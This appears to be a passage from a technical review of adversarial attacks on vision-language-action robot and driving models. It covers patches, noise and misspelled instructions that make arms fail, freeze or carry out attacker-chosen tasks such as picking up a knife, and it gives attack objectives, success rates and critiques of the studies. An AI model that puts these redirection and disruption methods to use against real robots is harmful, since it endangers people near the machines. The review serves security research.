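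The table gives average failure rates over the four LIBERO suites. OpenVLA-OFT is a later, fine-tuned version of OpenVLA.

| Model | No patch | Random patch | EDPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |

EDPA affects the newer models less, but still substantially. The random patch is the better baseline, because any square in the image can hide something or distract the model. A random patch nearly doubled OpenVLA's failure rate in Xu and colleagues' tests, but added only about five percentage points in the UADA paper. The UADA researchers placed their patches where they wouldn't cover objects or the robot, whereas Xu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may sometimes cover important objects.

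OpenVLA-OFT and π0 also use a camera on the robot's wrist, which may help them recover information that a patch disrupts in the main view. The comparison doesn't establish this, since the models differ in other ways. It may also overstate what one physical patch could do to these two models, because the researchers inserted a separate patch into each camera's images. They couldn't calculate how a single patch would look from both cameras as the arm moved.

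EDPA's patch drew OpenVLA's attention from the arm and the objects to itself. The patch also looked a little like a robot arm, as did UADA's and UPA's patches. Xu and colleagues suspect that OpenVLA's vision encoder has overfitted to the arm's appearance, because the arm fills a large part of nearly every training image. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training an encoder on more varied images.

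Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Fails*, also attacked the link between image and text, but let the attacker change both. Their test suite, VLA-Fool, includes text attacks, image attacks and a cross-modal attack that maximizes

(1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, w′ⱼ)|.

Here pᵢ is the embedding of the i-th of N image squares, wⱼ is the embedding of the j-th of M words, and primes mark the altered versions. If the attack lowers the similarity between the bowl's square and the word "bowl" from 0.30 to 0.05, that pair adds 0.25 to the sum. EDPA uses nearly the same expression in part of its objective but keeps the words fixed.

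The victim was a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO. The table shows a selection of the average failure rates.

| Change | Failed tasks |
|---|---|
| Words chosen with the model's gradients | 79.2% |
| Random code added after the instruction | 82.3% |
| Gaussian noise in the image | 48.5% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise in the image | 84.9% |
| Patch resembling an object in the scene | 75.4% |
| Patch on the robot arm | 100% |
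| Image and text changed together | 95.6–100% |

A patch on the arm already caused every task to fail, so the failure rates don't show that changing both inputs works better than changing one. Yan and colleagues conclude that breaking the match between image and text is sufficient and necessary to make the robot fail. Their experiments support at most the claim that it is sufficient, because they don't rule out failures in which the match stays intact.

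The lower figures in the table are hard to interpret without a failure rate for unaltered inputs. Under Gaussian noise, OpenVLA failed 21.4% of the Spatial tasks and 19.1% of the Goal tasks. Other studies found that with no attack it failed about 15% of the Spatial tasks and 21% to 27% of the Goal tasks, so the noise may have had almost no effect on those two suites. Yan and colleagues ran each task only five times and stopped each run after 200 steps, which is short for the Long tasks.

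Some text attacks change what the robot should do. If an attacker adds "not" to an instruction or replaces "red" with "blue", a robot that correctly follows the new wording will fail the original task. If the attacker replaces "the black bowl" with "the one", even a person might not know which object to pick up. The failure rates for altered instructions therefore include both model errors and reasonable responses to a different or unclear request.

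### Making the arm freeze

An attacker can also try to stop the arm altogether. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, computed image noise that makes a VLA output a token for doing nothing or for ending its sequence of actions. The attacker has full access to the model but doesn't know what the user will ask, so the noise has to work with many instructions. The objective is

min over δ, max over p, of L(freeze, x + δ, p),

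where L is low if the model is likely to output the freezing token, x is the image, δ is the noise and p is the instruction. The inner step replaces words with synonyms to find instructions under which the robot is most likely to keep moving. The outer step then improves the noise for those instructions. One search changed "scale" to "weighing machine" and later drifted to "see cable car", so the noise also had to work with nonsense.

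The table shows how often the noise froze each model at a budget of 4/255. The middle column is for noise computed on 20 instructions written by a language model, without the search for harder wordings.

| Model | One instruction | 20 instructions | FreezeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 17.0% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 20.1% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| π0 | 2.5% | 49.1% | 59.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from using many instructions. Searching for harder instructions adds two or three percentage points for OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, and about eleven for π0. The description of π0 is puzzling because the original model outputs continuous numbers and has no end-of-sequence token. The experiment may have used a later variant that does output tokens.

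These percentages are the share of altered images that make the model freeze, not the share of tasks that fail. A robot that freezes for one step could still finish its task if the next image lets it move again.

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that an arm frozen by adversarial noise is likely to stay frozen. Noise that causes a wrong movement also changes the camera's view, so it may not work on the next image. If the arm stays still, the view barely changes and the noise keeps working. The argument is sound for a quiet workbench, but a person's hand, a moving object or a change in the light could alter the image enough to stop the noise from working. Running each task to its end in a changing scene would show how long the arm stays frozen.

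A frozen arm may look as if it has finished or is waiting for a command, so an operator could take a while to notice the failure. The paper mentions surgery and manufacturing as settings where a delay could do harm, but its experiments include neither.

### Making the task longer

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, attack the instruction and leave the camera images alone. Their attacker is a small language model that edits the user's text and learns from the results. It needs no access to the VLA's internals, but it has to observe simulated runs during training. Its reward is

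R = Rₒ − λ · P,

where Rₒ measures how much worse the robot performs, P is a penalty for conspicuous edits and λ sets the penalty's weight. For task failure, Rₒ is 1 if the robot succeeds with the original text and fails with the edited one. Wu and colleagues trained separate attackers to cause failures, longer runs and constraint violations.

They trained the attackers against π0.5, a successor to π0, on 28 LIBERO tasks. They then tested the attackers on the other 12 tasks with six VLAs, including π0 and π0.5. The table gives averages over the six models before and after the edits.

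| Suite | Successful tasks | Steps per run | Violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 95.6% → 86.7% | 127 → 248 | 601 → 638 |
| Object | 97.8% → 88.9% | 149 → 210 | 685 → 680 |
| Goal | 100% → 51.1% | 104 → 263 | 272 → 704 |
| Long | 82.2% → 66.7% | 355 → 408 | 913 → 1,269 |
| All | 93.9% → 73.3% | 184 → 282 | 618 → 823 |

Goal is by far the most vulnerable suite. Its tasks share the same objects and layout, so a model can tell them apart only by reading the instruction. In the other suites, a model can often infer the task from the scene. In VLA-Fool, adding random code to the instruction made OpenVLA fail every Goal task, which fits this explanation.

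The runs are longer partly because some of them fail. A robot that never completes its task continues until the time limit, which raises the average run length even if its movements are no less efficient. To show that an attack slows the robot without making it fail, a study would have to compare only the runs that still succeed.

The attacker trained to cause failures changed only 13 characters on average, but the one trained to lengthen runs changed 122, so Wu and colleagues' description of the edits as small fits only the first. The instruction "Pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket" has 52 characters, and a user who reads the text would probably notice an edit more than twice that long. As with VLA-Fool, an edit may also change the task the robot should perform.

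Each success rate for one model on one suite comes from only 15 runs, so a single run changes it by almost seven percentage points. The overall 20.6-point fall is much more reliable because it comes from 360 runs.

### Failures and physical danger

Most of these results measure how often tasks failed, while FreezeVLA's measure how often altered images stopped the model. Neither measure shows how often an arm hit something.

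The UADA paper reports a test on a real arm from Universal Robots. In 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects with the patch present, the arm failed just over 43% of the time. The main text gives no failure rate for this arm without a patch, so it is unclear how many of the failures the patch caused. The researchers also observed erratic movements that they consider a serious risk to people nearby. These movements are more relevant to safety than the failure rate, but the researchers didn't count collisions or measure forces.

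Wu and colleagues count constraint violations, which include collisions, joints pushed past their limits, excessive force and abnormally large actions. The number per run rose by a third. Unlike an unfinished task, these violations are signs of physical danger.

However, the count is hard to translate into injuries or damage. Even without an attack, the robots committed 618 violations in an average run of 184 steps, or more than three per step, while completing 94% of their tasks, so many of these violations must be minor. The total also doesn't distinguish a brief touch from a hard collision, and it can rise just because a run lasts longer.

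Violations also increased unevenly, more than doubling on Goal but hardly changing on Spatial and Object. For one model, InternVLA-M1, they fell from 476 to 130 per run on Spatial, so the edit apparently made the arm safer when it was meant to make it more dangerous.

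## Can an attack make a robot arm carry out a different task?

Attacks have made a physical robot arm pick up a knife when the user asked for a carrot. In this kind of attack, called task redirection, the robot completes a task the attacker chose while the user's instruction is still in effect. Studies of redirection usually count a run as a success only if the robot finishes the attacker's task, so a high success rate is stronger evidence that the attacker controls the arm than a high rate of task failure under attacks that only disrupt it.

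### Why redirection is harder than failure

*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026) divides the task of putting a bowl on a plate into six stages, from reaching for the bowl to releasing it. An attacker who only wants the task to fail needs to ruin just one stage. If an attack ruins each stage with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, the task fails 88% of the time. An attacker who wants the robot to carry out a different task needs all six stages to work. Even if the attack gets each stage right 90% of the time, the robot completes the attacker's task in only 53% of runs.

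Small errors also change sides. When the goal is failure, errors that grow from step to step help the attacker. When the goal is another task, they push the robot off the attacker's path too. Puthumanaillam and colleagues prove a limit on this effect. Let εₖ be the difference between the robot's action at step k and the action that the attacker's task requires from the robot's current position. After K steps, the robot's distance from a successful run of the attacker's task is at most

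B · Σₖ α^(K−1−k) · εₖ,

where B measures how strongly actions affect the robot's state and α measures how much an existing deviation can grow in one step. With α at 1.1 and 20 steps, an error in the first step counts about six times as much as the same error in the last.

The attack also has to overcome the user's instruction again and again, because the model receives the instruction every time it chooses an action.

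Attackers deal with these difficulties by using what the model has already learned to do. They first give the model the target instruction directly and record how it behaves. They then search for a patch, noise or a change of wording that produces the same behavior when the model receives the user's instruction instead. They can therefore only redirect a robot to tasks that its model can already perform.

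### When the reasoning and the instruction disagree

TRAP, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, attacks VLAs that write a chain of thought before they act. Huang and colleagues first tested how much this reasoning controls the action in three models. GraspVLA reasons by predicting a box around the object and a pose for grasping it, MolmoAct by predicting a path for the movement, and InstructVLA by describing the next subtask in words.

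In the conflict test, a model produced its reasoning for one instruction, such as "pick apple". The researchers then swapped in a different instruction, such as "pick knife", kept the reasoning about the apple and let the model choose an action. They repeated the swap at every step. In a second test, they masked the instruction, leaving only the image and the reasoning.

| Share of runs | GraspVLA | MolmoAct |
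|---|---|---|
| Completed the task normally | 94.2% | 50.40% |
| Completed it with the instruction masked | 92.6% | 17.35% |
| In conflict, completed the task in the reasoning | 94.2% | 12.94% |
| In conflict, completed the task in the instruction | 0% | 16.26% |

GraspVLA followed the reasoning as reliably as if there had been no conflict. This is less surprising given that GraspVLA only grasps objects, and nearly all its instructions consist of "pick up" and a name. Once the model has a box around the apple and a pose for the gripper, the instruction provides no further information.

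MolmoAct followed the instruction and the reasoning nearly equally often, but it completed one of the two tasks in only about 29% of the conflict runs, compared with 50% normally. Contradictory signals seem more likely to confuse MolmoAct than to make it follow either one. Huang and colleagues conclude that instruction and reasoning compete, and that reasoning is a vital driver of the final action. The claim about reasoning fits GraspVLA much better than MolmoAct.

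### How TRAP steers the reasoning and the action

TRAP computes a patch that minimizes

L(reasoning) + λ · L(action),

where λ is 1 for MolmoAct and GraspVLA and 2 for InstructVLA. The first loss is

−Σₜ log P(r*ₜ | r*₁, …, r*ₜ₋₁, Õ, I).

Here r*ₜ is the t-th token of the reasoning the attacker wants, Õ is the camera image with the patch, and I is the user's unchanged instruction. Suppose the reasoning the attacker wants is a box around the knife, given by four coordinates. If the model assigns each correct coordinate a probability of 0.5, the loss is 2.77. If the patch raises each probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.42.

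The second loss compares the robot's actions with the ones the attacker wants. For MolmoAct, which outputs movement tokens, this loss has the same form as the first. For the other two models, it's the squared distance between the planned path and the target path.

Huang and colleagues ran each model without a patch, under the attacker's instruction and in the same arrangement of objects, to get the target reasoning and actions. They computed one patch per task from 25 arrangements and tested it on those and on 10 new ones, so the patch couldn't depend on the carrot and the knife always lying in the same places.

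The table shows how often the robot completed the attacker's task in simulation. The tests of MolmoAct and InstructVLA used SimplerEnv, a simulator for robot policies, and the tests of GraspVLA used tasks built on LIBERO.

| Attack | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the patch | 0.97% | 3.39% | 0.32% |
| Actions only | 9.68% | 6.77% | 0% |
| Reasoning only | 49.52% | 4.03% | 69.04% |
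| TRAP (both) | 48.06% | 33.71% | 75.84% |
| TRAP, new arrangements | 48.00% | 31.60% | 75.20% |

The attack's 48% success rate on MolmoAct is probably close to the highest possible. The model normally completed only about half of its tasks in the conflict test, so even a perfect attack would presumably succeed only about half the time. The comparison is rough because the conflict test used ten pairs of tasks and the attack used five.

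Steering only the reasoning failed on InstructVLA. The model wrote the subtask that the attacker wanted but then repeated the same movement over and over. Its internal states were far from those it produces in normal use. Adding the action loss kept them closer to normal, and the success rate rose from 4% to 34%.

The attack's effect on MolmoAct depended on patch size. With a patch covering about 1.9% of the image, the robot mostly did what the user asked. At 2.6% it hardly moved, and it switched to the attacker's task only with larger patches. This fits the idea that the user's instruction and the patch act as competing signals, and that at some sizes in between neither controls the robot.

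The attacker also needs to know roughly what the user will ask. When Huang and colleagues computed a single patch for several instructions that named objects on the table, it succeeded in only 0.7% of MolmoAct's runs, 6% of GraspVLA's and 25% of InstructVLA's. When the instructions named objects that weren't there, the rates rose to 35.7%, 21% and 65%. A patch evidently works better when the user's instruction gives the robot nothing to reach for.

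### The Hijack Score

The ASR treats an attack that almost works the same as one that does nothing. Huang and colleagues therefore also report a Hijack Score, which compares the gripper's path with two reference paths, one from a normal run of the attacker's task and one from a normal run of the user's task. Ye and colleagues later used a version that, apart from a tiny constant to avoid division by zero, is

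H = (s_target − s_source) / (s_target + s_source), where s = 1/d.

Dynamic time warping measures the distance d between two paths by matching up their points, even if one movement is slower than the other. If the gripper's path is at distance 2 from the target path and 6 from the source path, the similarities are 1/2 and 1/6. Their difference is 1/3 and their sum is 2/3, so H is 0.5. An H of 1 means the path matches the attacker's task, −1 means it matches the user's, and 0 means it is equally far from both.

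The score measures only relative distance, so distances of 20 and 60 also give 0.5, even though the gripper is then ten times as far from both paths. It also doesn't measure whether the gripper is holding anything.

Real scores stay well inside the two extremes because the two tasks in a pair share a table and a starting position, so even a perfect run of one looks somewhat like the other. In the conflict test, GraspVLA completed the task described in its reasoning almost every time but averaged only 0.53. MolmoAct and InstructVLA both scored about 0.05. In the TRAP tests, random noise averaged −0.34.

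The score helps distinguish attacks that fail in different ways. The attack on MolmoAct's actions alone scored 0.13, so it bent the arm's path toward the attacker's object, even though the robot completed the attacker's task in fewer than 10% of runs.

### The printed patch and the knife

Huang and colleagues then tested TRAP on GraspVLA with a physical Franka arm. The user's instruction was "pick up carrot", and the attack aimed to make the arm pick up a knife instead. With a 20 by 20 centimeter printed patch flat on the table, the attack changed the model's reasoning at least once in 13 of 15 trials. The robot picked up the knife in 5 trials.

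The gap between 13 and 5 shows how much harder it is to control a whole task than a single step. Huang and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the arm's movement, which made the camera image differ more and more from the images used to compute the patch. In other cases the model drew its box around the patch itself, possibly because the pattern had come to resemble the knife.

They also enlarged the patch to 57 by 43 centimeters and used it as a tablecloth under the objects. They made two versions, both modeled on an ordinary picture. With the version computed by PGD, the robot picked up the knife in 19 of 50 trials. The other version, made by a small image-generating network, had a smoother pattern and kept more of the picture's appearance. It worked almost as often, in 17 of 50 trials.

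These results are better than expected from the simulations. In simulation, covering the central 10% of the patch cut the success rate to 2.8% for MolmoAct, 20% for InstructVLA and zero for GraspVLA. Objects on a tablecloth also cover part of its pattern, but the tablecloth had about six times the area of the smaller patch, so enough of the pattern may have stayed visible.

### Correcting the attack as the arm moves

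TRAP takes its target actions from recorded runs, and these actions can be wrong for the arm's position once the attack starts to work. Suppose the user wants cream cheese in a basket and the attacker wants milk there instead. In the recording, the arm heads straight for the milk. Under attack, it may first drift toward the cream cheese and reach a position that isn't in the recording. If it then took the recorded action for that moment, perhaps lowering the gripper to grasp the milk, it would miss.

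In October 2026, Ye and colleagues presented TRACO, which updates the targets as the attack changes the robot's path. They run the robot in simulation with the current noise or patch and save the positions it reaches. At some of these positions, they give the model the clean image and the attacker's instruction, and record what it would do as the new targets. They then adjust the noise or patch to bring the model's output under the user's instruction closer to these targets, and run the robot again.

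TRACO also concentrates on the point where progress stalls, called the frontier. At a series of checkpoints, it compares the gripper's position with its position in a successful run of the attacker's task. The frontier is the last checkpoint before the error first exceeds a tolerance, which is 4 centimeters in LIBERO. If the errors at five checkpoints are 1, 2, 3, 7 and 2 centimeters, the frontier is the third checkpoint. The fifth doesn't count because the robot had already left the path at the fourth.

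The attack then minimizes

½ · (F² + P²),

where F is the average mismatch at the frontier and P is the average mismatch at the earlier checkpoints. If F is 0.6 and P is 0.2, squaring makes the frontier weigh three times as much in the next adjustment. The earlier checkpoints still count, because a change that fixes the grasp is useless if the arm no longer reaches the object.

Ye and colleagues tested five VLAs on LIBERO. The table shows how often the robot completed the attacker's task, first with a baseline attack that matches actions from recorded runs, then with TRACO. These results are for arrangements that the attacker had used to compute the attack.

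| Model | Whole-image noise | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| PI | 54.8% → 89.2% | 56.0% → 69.6% |
| GR00T | 63.2% → 96.4% | 36.0% → 50.8% |
| LangForce | 76.4% → 89.6% | 68.8% → 69.2% |
| FAST | 11.6% → 56.8% | 48.4% → 58.8% |
| OFT | 28.4% → 94.0% | 23.6% → 19.2% |
| Average | 46.9% → 85.2% | 46.6% → 53.5% |

TRACO is a large improvement over the baseline for noise and a modest one for patches. With patches, it succeeded in one more run out of 250 for LangForce. For OFT, it did slightly worse than the baseline, by 11 runs, which could be chance. In new arrangements, the averages rose from 43.2% to 75.9% for noise and from 46.2% to 50.6% for patches.

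The noise and patch columns don't cover the same tasks. All the patch tasks involve moving an object to a destination, and the attacker changes either the object or the destination. In some of the noise tasks, the attacker's goal is further from the user's request. In one, the user asks the robot to put cream cheese in a bowl, and the attacker makes it turn on a stove. The noise results are therefore more impressive, but adding noise requires access to the camera feed.

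The researchers tested the two parts of TRACO separately on PI, which follows the design of π0. With noise, updating the targets raised the success rate from 43.6% to 58.4%, and concentrating on the frontier raised it to 89.2%. Without concentrating on the frontier, a new adjustment often undid earlier progress. The robot fell back to an earlier checkpoint after 21.9% of rounds, compared with 7.7% with the full method. With patches, concentrating on the frontier made less difference, raising the success rate from 64.8% to 69.6%.

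Ye and colleagues also applied TRACO to TRAP's attack on InstructVLA, keeping TRAP's losses for reasoning and actions. This raised the attack's success rate from 64.0% to 72.8% in familiar arrangements and from 44.0% to 53.6% in new ones. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, TRAP succeeded almost as often in new arrangements as in familiar ones. They computed each patch from 25 arrangements, while Ye and colleagues used five, so the later study's patches may have been fitted too closely to a few scenes.

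TRACO took less computing time than the baselines, about 89 minutes per task compared with 396 for the noise attack on PI. But it needs the model's weights and around 50 trial runs for each task. An attacker who wants to redirect a particular robot therefore needs a copy of its model and a realistic simulation of its workplace.

### Rewording, other models and a second printed patch

Both research groups kept their attacks fixed and changed the wording of the user's instruction. A paraphrase might turn "pick orange" into "grasp the orange". Extra context might be the word "please" or a sentence about the other objects on the table.

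| Attack and model | Original | Paraphrased | Extra context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP on MolmoAct (Huang and colleagues) | 72.0% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| TRAP on InstructVLA (Huang and colleagues) | 67.4% | 25.1% | 44.8% |
| TRAP on InstructVLA (Ye and colleagues) | 64.0% | 24.4% | 16.8% |
| TRAP with TRACO on InstructVLA (Ye and colleagues) | 72.8% | 19.6% | 16.4% |
| TRACO noise, average of five models (Ye and colleagues) | 85.2% | 81.2% | 85.6% |

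Both studies find that paraphrasing a request removes most of TRAP's effect on InstructVLA. Paraphrasing also removes TRACO's advantage. A user who phrases a request in an unexpected way would often be safe from these patches, at least on this model.

Ye and colleagues point out that TRACO computes its attack under the original wording. That can't be the whole explanation, because the noise attacks also used one wording and still worked when it changed. Huang and colleagues suspect that InstructVLA is sensitive because it reasons in words, while MolmoAct reasons in paths. This seems plausible, but the tests of the models that resisted rewording least and most also differed in many other ways, including the simulator and the type of attack.

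The patches also work poorly on variants of the model they were computed on. Ye and colleagues computed patches on InstructVLA and tried them on a variant that writes no reasoning and receives the robot's joint positions. The robot completed the attacker's task in at most 12.0% of runs, and the Hijack Scores were negative, meaning its paths stayed closer to the user's task than to the attacker's. Huang and colleagues computed patches on a fine-tuned version of MolmoAct, and these succeeded 48% of the time on that version and 18% on the version without the fine-tuning.

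Ye and colleagues tested the attack physically on a small SO-101 arm controlled by a GR00T model, with the printed patch fixed to a wall. The user asked for a toy bee, and the attacker wanted the robot to pick up a watch instead. Without a patch, the robot picked up the bee in all 15 trials when asked for the bee, and the watch in 14 of 15 when asked for the watch. When asked for the bee with TRACO's patch on the wall, it picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 with the baseline's patch. Fifteen trials are too few to establish that TRACO's patch works better than the baseline's.

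### A preset action behind a natural-looking patch

DURA, which Han and colleagues presented in August 2026, has a simpler goal. It makes the arm perform one preset action, such as staying still or moving forward, whenever the attack's patch is in view. The patches look like ordinary pictures, and one version of the attack doesn't require the model's weights.

DURA uses a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. It starts with an ordinary picture, adds some noise and lets the generator clean it up again. At each step it applies

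z ← Denoise(0.8 · z + 0.2 · z_clean) − s · g,

where z is the generator's internal version of the patch, z_clean is the version without an attack, s is the step size and g is the direction that moves the robot's output away from the target action. Subtracting g brings the output closer to the target, while the other terms keep the patch looking like a picture.

DURA computes g from gradients when the attacker has access to the model. Otherwise, the attacker estimates g by querying the model with many slightly different patches and observing the actions it predicts for each. The main tests used 2,048 queries for each of 100 updates, or about 205,000 queries per patch. At OpenVLA's usual speed of about six steps per second, these would take more than nine hours. An operator who logs requests would almost certainly notice them, but an attacker with their own copy of the robot could query it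 in private.

DURA's attack success rate counts any failed task, so a better measure of control is what Han and colleagues call attack precision, the share of steps in a run in which the robot performs the target action. For example, if the attacker wants the arm to stay still and it does so in 164 of 200 steps, the precision is 82%. Attack precision against OpenVLA averaged 82% when the attacker had the model's weights and 67.3% when the attacker didn't. With no patch, the robot already matched the target action in 25.0% of steps.

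In a demonstration, a Franka arm was moving a slice of bread to a basket when Han and colleagues brought a printed patch into view. The arm stopped, resumed when they took the patch away, and stopped again when they put it back. They don't report the number of trials, but the sequence suggests that the patch caused the stops.

This lets an attacker disable the robot but not redirect it to a different task. Like the earlier preset-action attack TMA, DURA aims for the same action at every step, but picking up a knife takes a sequence of different actions. Sun and colleagues did combine single movements to hijack the routes of simulated cars and take them to a chosen destination, but they needed a screen rather than a printed patch so that the patch could change as the car moved.

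### A few letters in the instruction

In June 2026, Puthumanaillam and colleagues showed that an attacker can redirect a robot without changing the image. In their example, the attacker changes the user's instruction from "put the bowl on the stove" to "put the bowl on the staove", and the robot puts the bowl on the plate.

The researchers require the changed instruction to stay readable and close to the original. A person must still understand it as the original command, and it may not mention the attacker's target. An attack counts as a success only if the robot completes the attacker's task and fails the user's.

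The search for a misspelling resembles TRACO. The researchers compare the model's actions under each candidate with its actions under the two plain instructions, and score the candidate with

max(0, d_target − d_user + μ),

where the two distances measure how far its actions are from those for each task and μ is a safety margin. With distances of 0.3 and 0.8 and a margin of 0.1, the loss is zero, because the actions are clearly closer to the attacker's task. With the distances reversed, it is 0.6. The best candidates then control the simulated robot, and the positions it reaches become part of the next round of scoring.

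On LIBERO, the attack's success rate against nine VLAs ranged from 82.8% (VLA-0, which writes its actions as text) to 97.5% (π0.5), and was above 90% for seven of them. The attack changed about 3.4 characters on average across the models.

These rates are higher than TRACO's partly because the test was easier. Puthumanaillam and colleagues left out cases where the model couldn't perform both tasks under plain instructions. More importantly, they searched for a new misspelling in each scene and then tested it in that same scene, from the same starting position. A rate of 97.5% means the search almost always found a misspelling that worked in the scene it came from, but it doesn't show that "staove" would still send the bowl to the plate if someone moved the plate.

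The same difference helps explain why the attackers in Wu and colleagues' study changed more characters and caused less harm. They had to edit instructions for tasks they had not trained on, without a fresh search for every scene.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues examined π0.5's internal states to find out how a misspelling affects the model. The model splits "staove" into the pieces "st", "a", "o" and "ve". When the researchers replaced the internal states for these pieces with the ones from the correct spelling, the model's first actions no longer resembled those for the attacker's task. Replacing the states for "put" or "bowl" made little difference, so the attack works through the phrase that names the destination.

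The experiment covers only the first actions and doesn't explain why "staove" should lead to the plate. The misspelling may make the destination unclear, so that the model falls back on another task it has learned in the same scene. The attacker would then only need to find a spelling that makes the model switch to the intended task. Trying to reach several targets from the same instruction would show how much choice the attacker has.

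The researchers also redirected models on a physical SO-100 arm, after fine-tuning them for that arm. They searched for the misspellings on the arm, so a real attacker would need considerable time with the robot or an identical one.

### Does written reasoning expose a robot to control?

TRAP argues that a chain of thought gives adversaries a new way to attack a model. Its best evidence is that attacking only the reasoning redirected GraspVLA in 69% of runs and MolmoAct in almost 50%, compared with zero and just under 10% for attacking only the actions. An attack on the reasoning only has to produce a box around the knife, and the model then works out the dozens of movements needed to reach it.

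But redirection doesn't require reasoning. Ye and colleagues describe no written reasoning in the five models they tested on LIBERO, and matching recorded actions was enough to redirect them in about 47% of runs, before TRACO improved the attack. MolmoAct does reason, but when Puthumanaillam and colleagues changed the instruction, the attack succeeded against it in 93.4% of cases, close to the middle of the nine models.

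Controlling a model's reasoning may not be sufficient either. Patches that steered only InstructVLA's reasoning succeeded in 4% of runs in one study and 11% in the other. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to train the same model with and without it and compute a new attack for each version. The test on the InstructVLA variant without reasoning reused patches from the original model, so it doesn't isolate that effect.

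Reasoning probably makes a robot more vulnerable to attack the more closely the robot's actions follow it. In GraspVLA, the actions follow the reasoning, so an attacker can control the arm by changing the reasoning, but an operator who sees a box around the knife also learns what the arm is about to do. An attacker gains less from changing the reasoning when the actions can depart from it, but then the operator can no longer rely on it either. Feng and colleagues exploited this in their attack on the driving model Alpamayo, which changed the car's path while leaving the explanation intact.

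## Do the attacks work on unseen models and in the physical world?

Someone attacking another company's robot usually doesn't have its model, so they have to compute the attack on a different model and rely on it transferring to the robot's. They also can't edit the camera image, so they have to put a pattern into the scene, where the viewing angle, distance and lighting change. Most studies test only one of these obstacles, either by digitally inserting a patch into an unseen model's input images or by printing a patch for a model whose weights the attacker has.

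### How a weakness passes from one model to another

An attack transfers when the victim's vision encoder responds to the altered pixels much as the attacker's does. Suppose a patch shifts an image's embedding by (1, 0) in the attacker's encoder, and a shift along the first axis makes a bowl harder to recognize. A victim with an identical encoder gets the same shift. If the developer has fine-tuned the encoder, the shift might be (0.7, 0.2), which keeps 70% of the harmful shift along the first axis. A separately trained encoder might hardly respond.

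Developers reuse whole VLMs as well as public encoders. OpenVLA and another robot model, UniVLA, both started from the public VLM Prismatic-7B, and π0.5 started from PaliGemma. A flaw in one of these base VLMs could therefore affect robots from several developers.

### Patches tried on three driving models

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* computed a patch on each of three driving VLMs and tested each patch on all three. Dolphins uses CLIP as its encoder and OmniDrive uses EVA-CLIP. LeapVAD perceives the scene through Qwen-VL, a general VLM whose encoder the paper counts as CLIP-based. In the CARLA simulator, a car approached either a crosswalk with a pedestrian or a stretch of highway with a concrete barrier, and the patch appeared on a roadside advertisement. The attack succeeded in a frame if the model recommended the attacker's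 chosen action, which was to accelerate at the crosswalk or turn right toward the barrier on the highway.

The search for a patch made small random changes, queried the model, and moved toward versions that brought the model's answer closer to a target sentence, so it didn't need the model's gradients. The paper reports about 6,000 queries per patch, but the search scored each version under five slightly different viewing conditions, so the true number may be closer to 30,000.

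The table shows the success rates at the crosswalk. Each row is a patch and each column is the model that received it.

| Patch computed on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Most patches lose some of their effect on a new model, but they remain dangerous. In the highway tests, patches succeeded in 73.9% to 85.7% of cases on the original model and 61.7% to 74.3% on the others. A single patch computed on all three models at once succeeded in 63.5% to 69.8% of cases.

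The paper concludes that shared encoders are the main reason for the transfer, because patches transferred especially well between the two models with CLIP-based encoders. This conclusion rests partly on an arithmetic error. The paper defines the transfer rate as the success rate on the new model divided by the success rate on the original one, so on OmniDrive the Dolphins patch has a transfer rate of 58.3/76.0, or 0.77, and the LeapVAD patch has one of 72.1/71.7, or 1.01. The paper gives 0.85 for the LeapVAD patch because it divides by OmniDrive's 84.4% instead.

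With the correct value, LeapVAD and OmniDrive average 0.91 across the two directions, while Dolphins and LeapVAD average 0.86, so transfer is stronger between the pair with different types of encoder. Neither average is very reliable, because the study covers only three models and five simulated drives per combination. The study is good evidence that patches transfer among these models, but it provides little evidence about why.

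### Attacking a robot through its ancestor

*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows the role of a shared origin more clearly. The attacker knows which public VLM the robot's model came from but has no access to the robot's model or to any other VLA.

The attack has two objectives. The first pushes the visual token that the language model receives for each square of the image away from its clean version, much as EDPA does, and adds a term for the absolute similarity between the two.

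The second objective removes evidence for the things the instruction mentions. A language model produces its next word by comparing its final internal state with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary. Pang and colleagues make the same comparison in a middle layer, using the states for image squares. If some of these states match the vector for "bowl", the attack changes the patch until the match weakens.

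They computed patches on three VLMs and tested them on OpenVLA in LIBERO. Without any patch, OpenVLA completed 68.8% of the tasks.

| Patch computed on | What the VLM shares with OpenVLA | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (random noise) | – | 49.0% |
| PaliGemma | Neither the language model nor the full encoder | 48.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | The language model | 43.8% |
| Prismatic-7B | Both, as its direct ancestor | 33.2% |

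The attack is stronger when the model used to create it is more closely related to the target model. The results also suggest that a shared language model isn't enough for an attack to transfer, since the LLaVA patch did only slightly better than noise.

The direct ancestor's patch is still much weaker than an attack with full access. More than half of the drop in OpenVLA's success comes from having any patch in the image. The random patch lowers success by about 20 percentage points, and the computed pattern lowers it by another 16. On UniVLA, the corresponding drops are 26 and 22 points.

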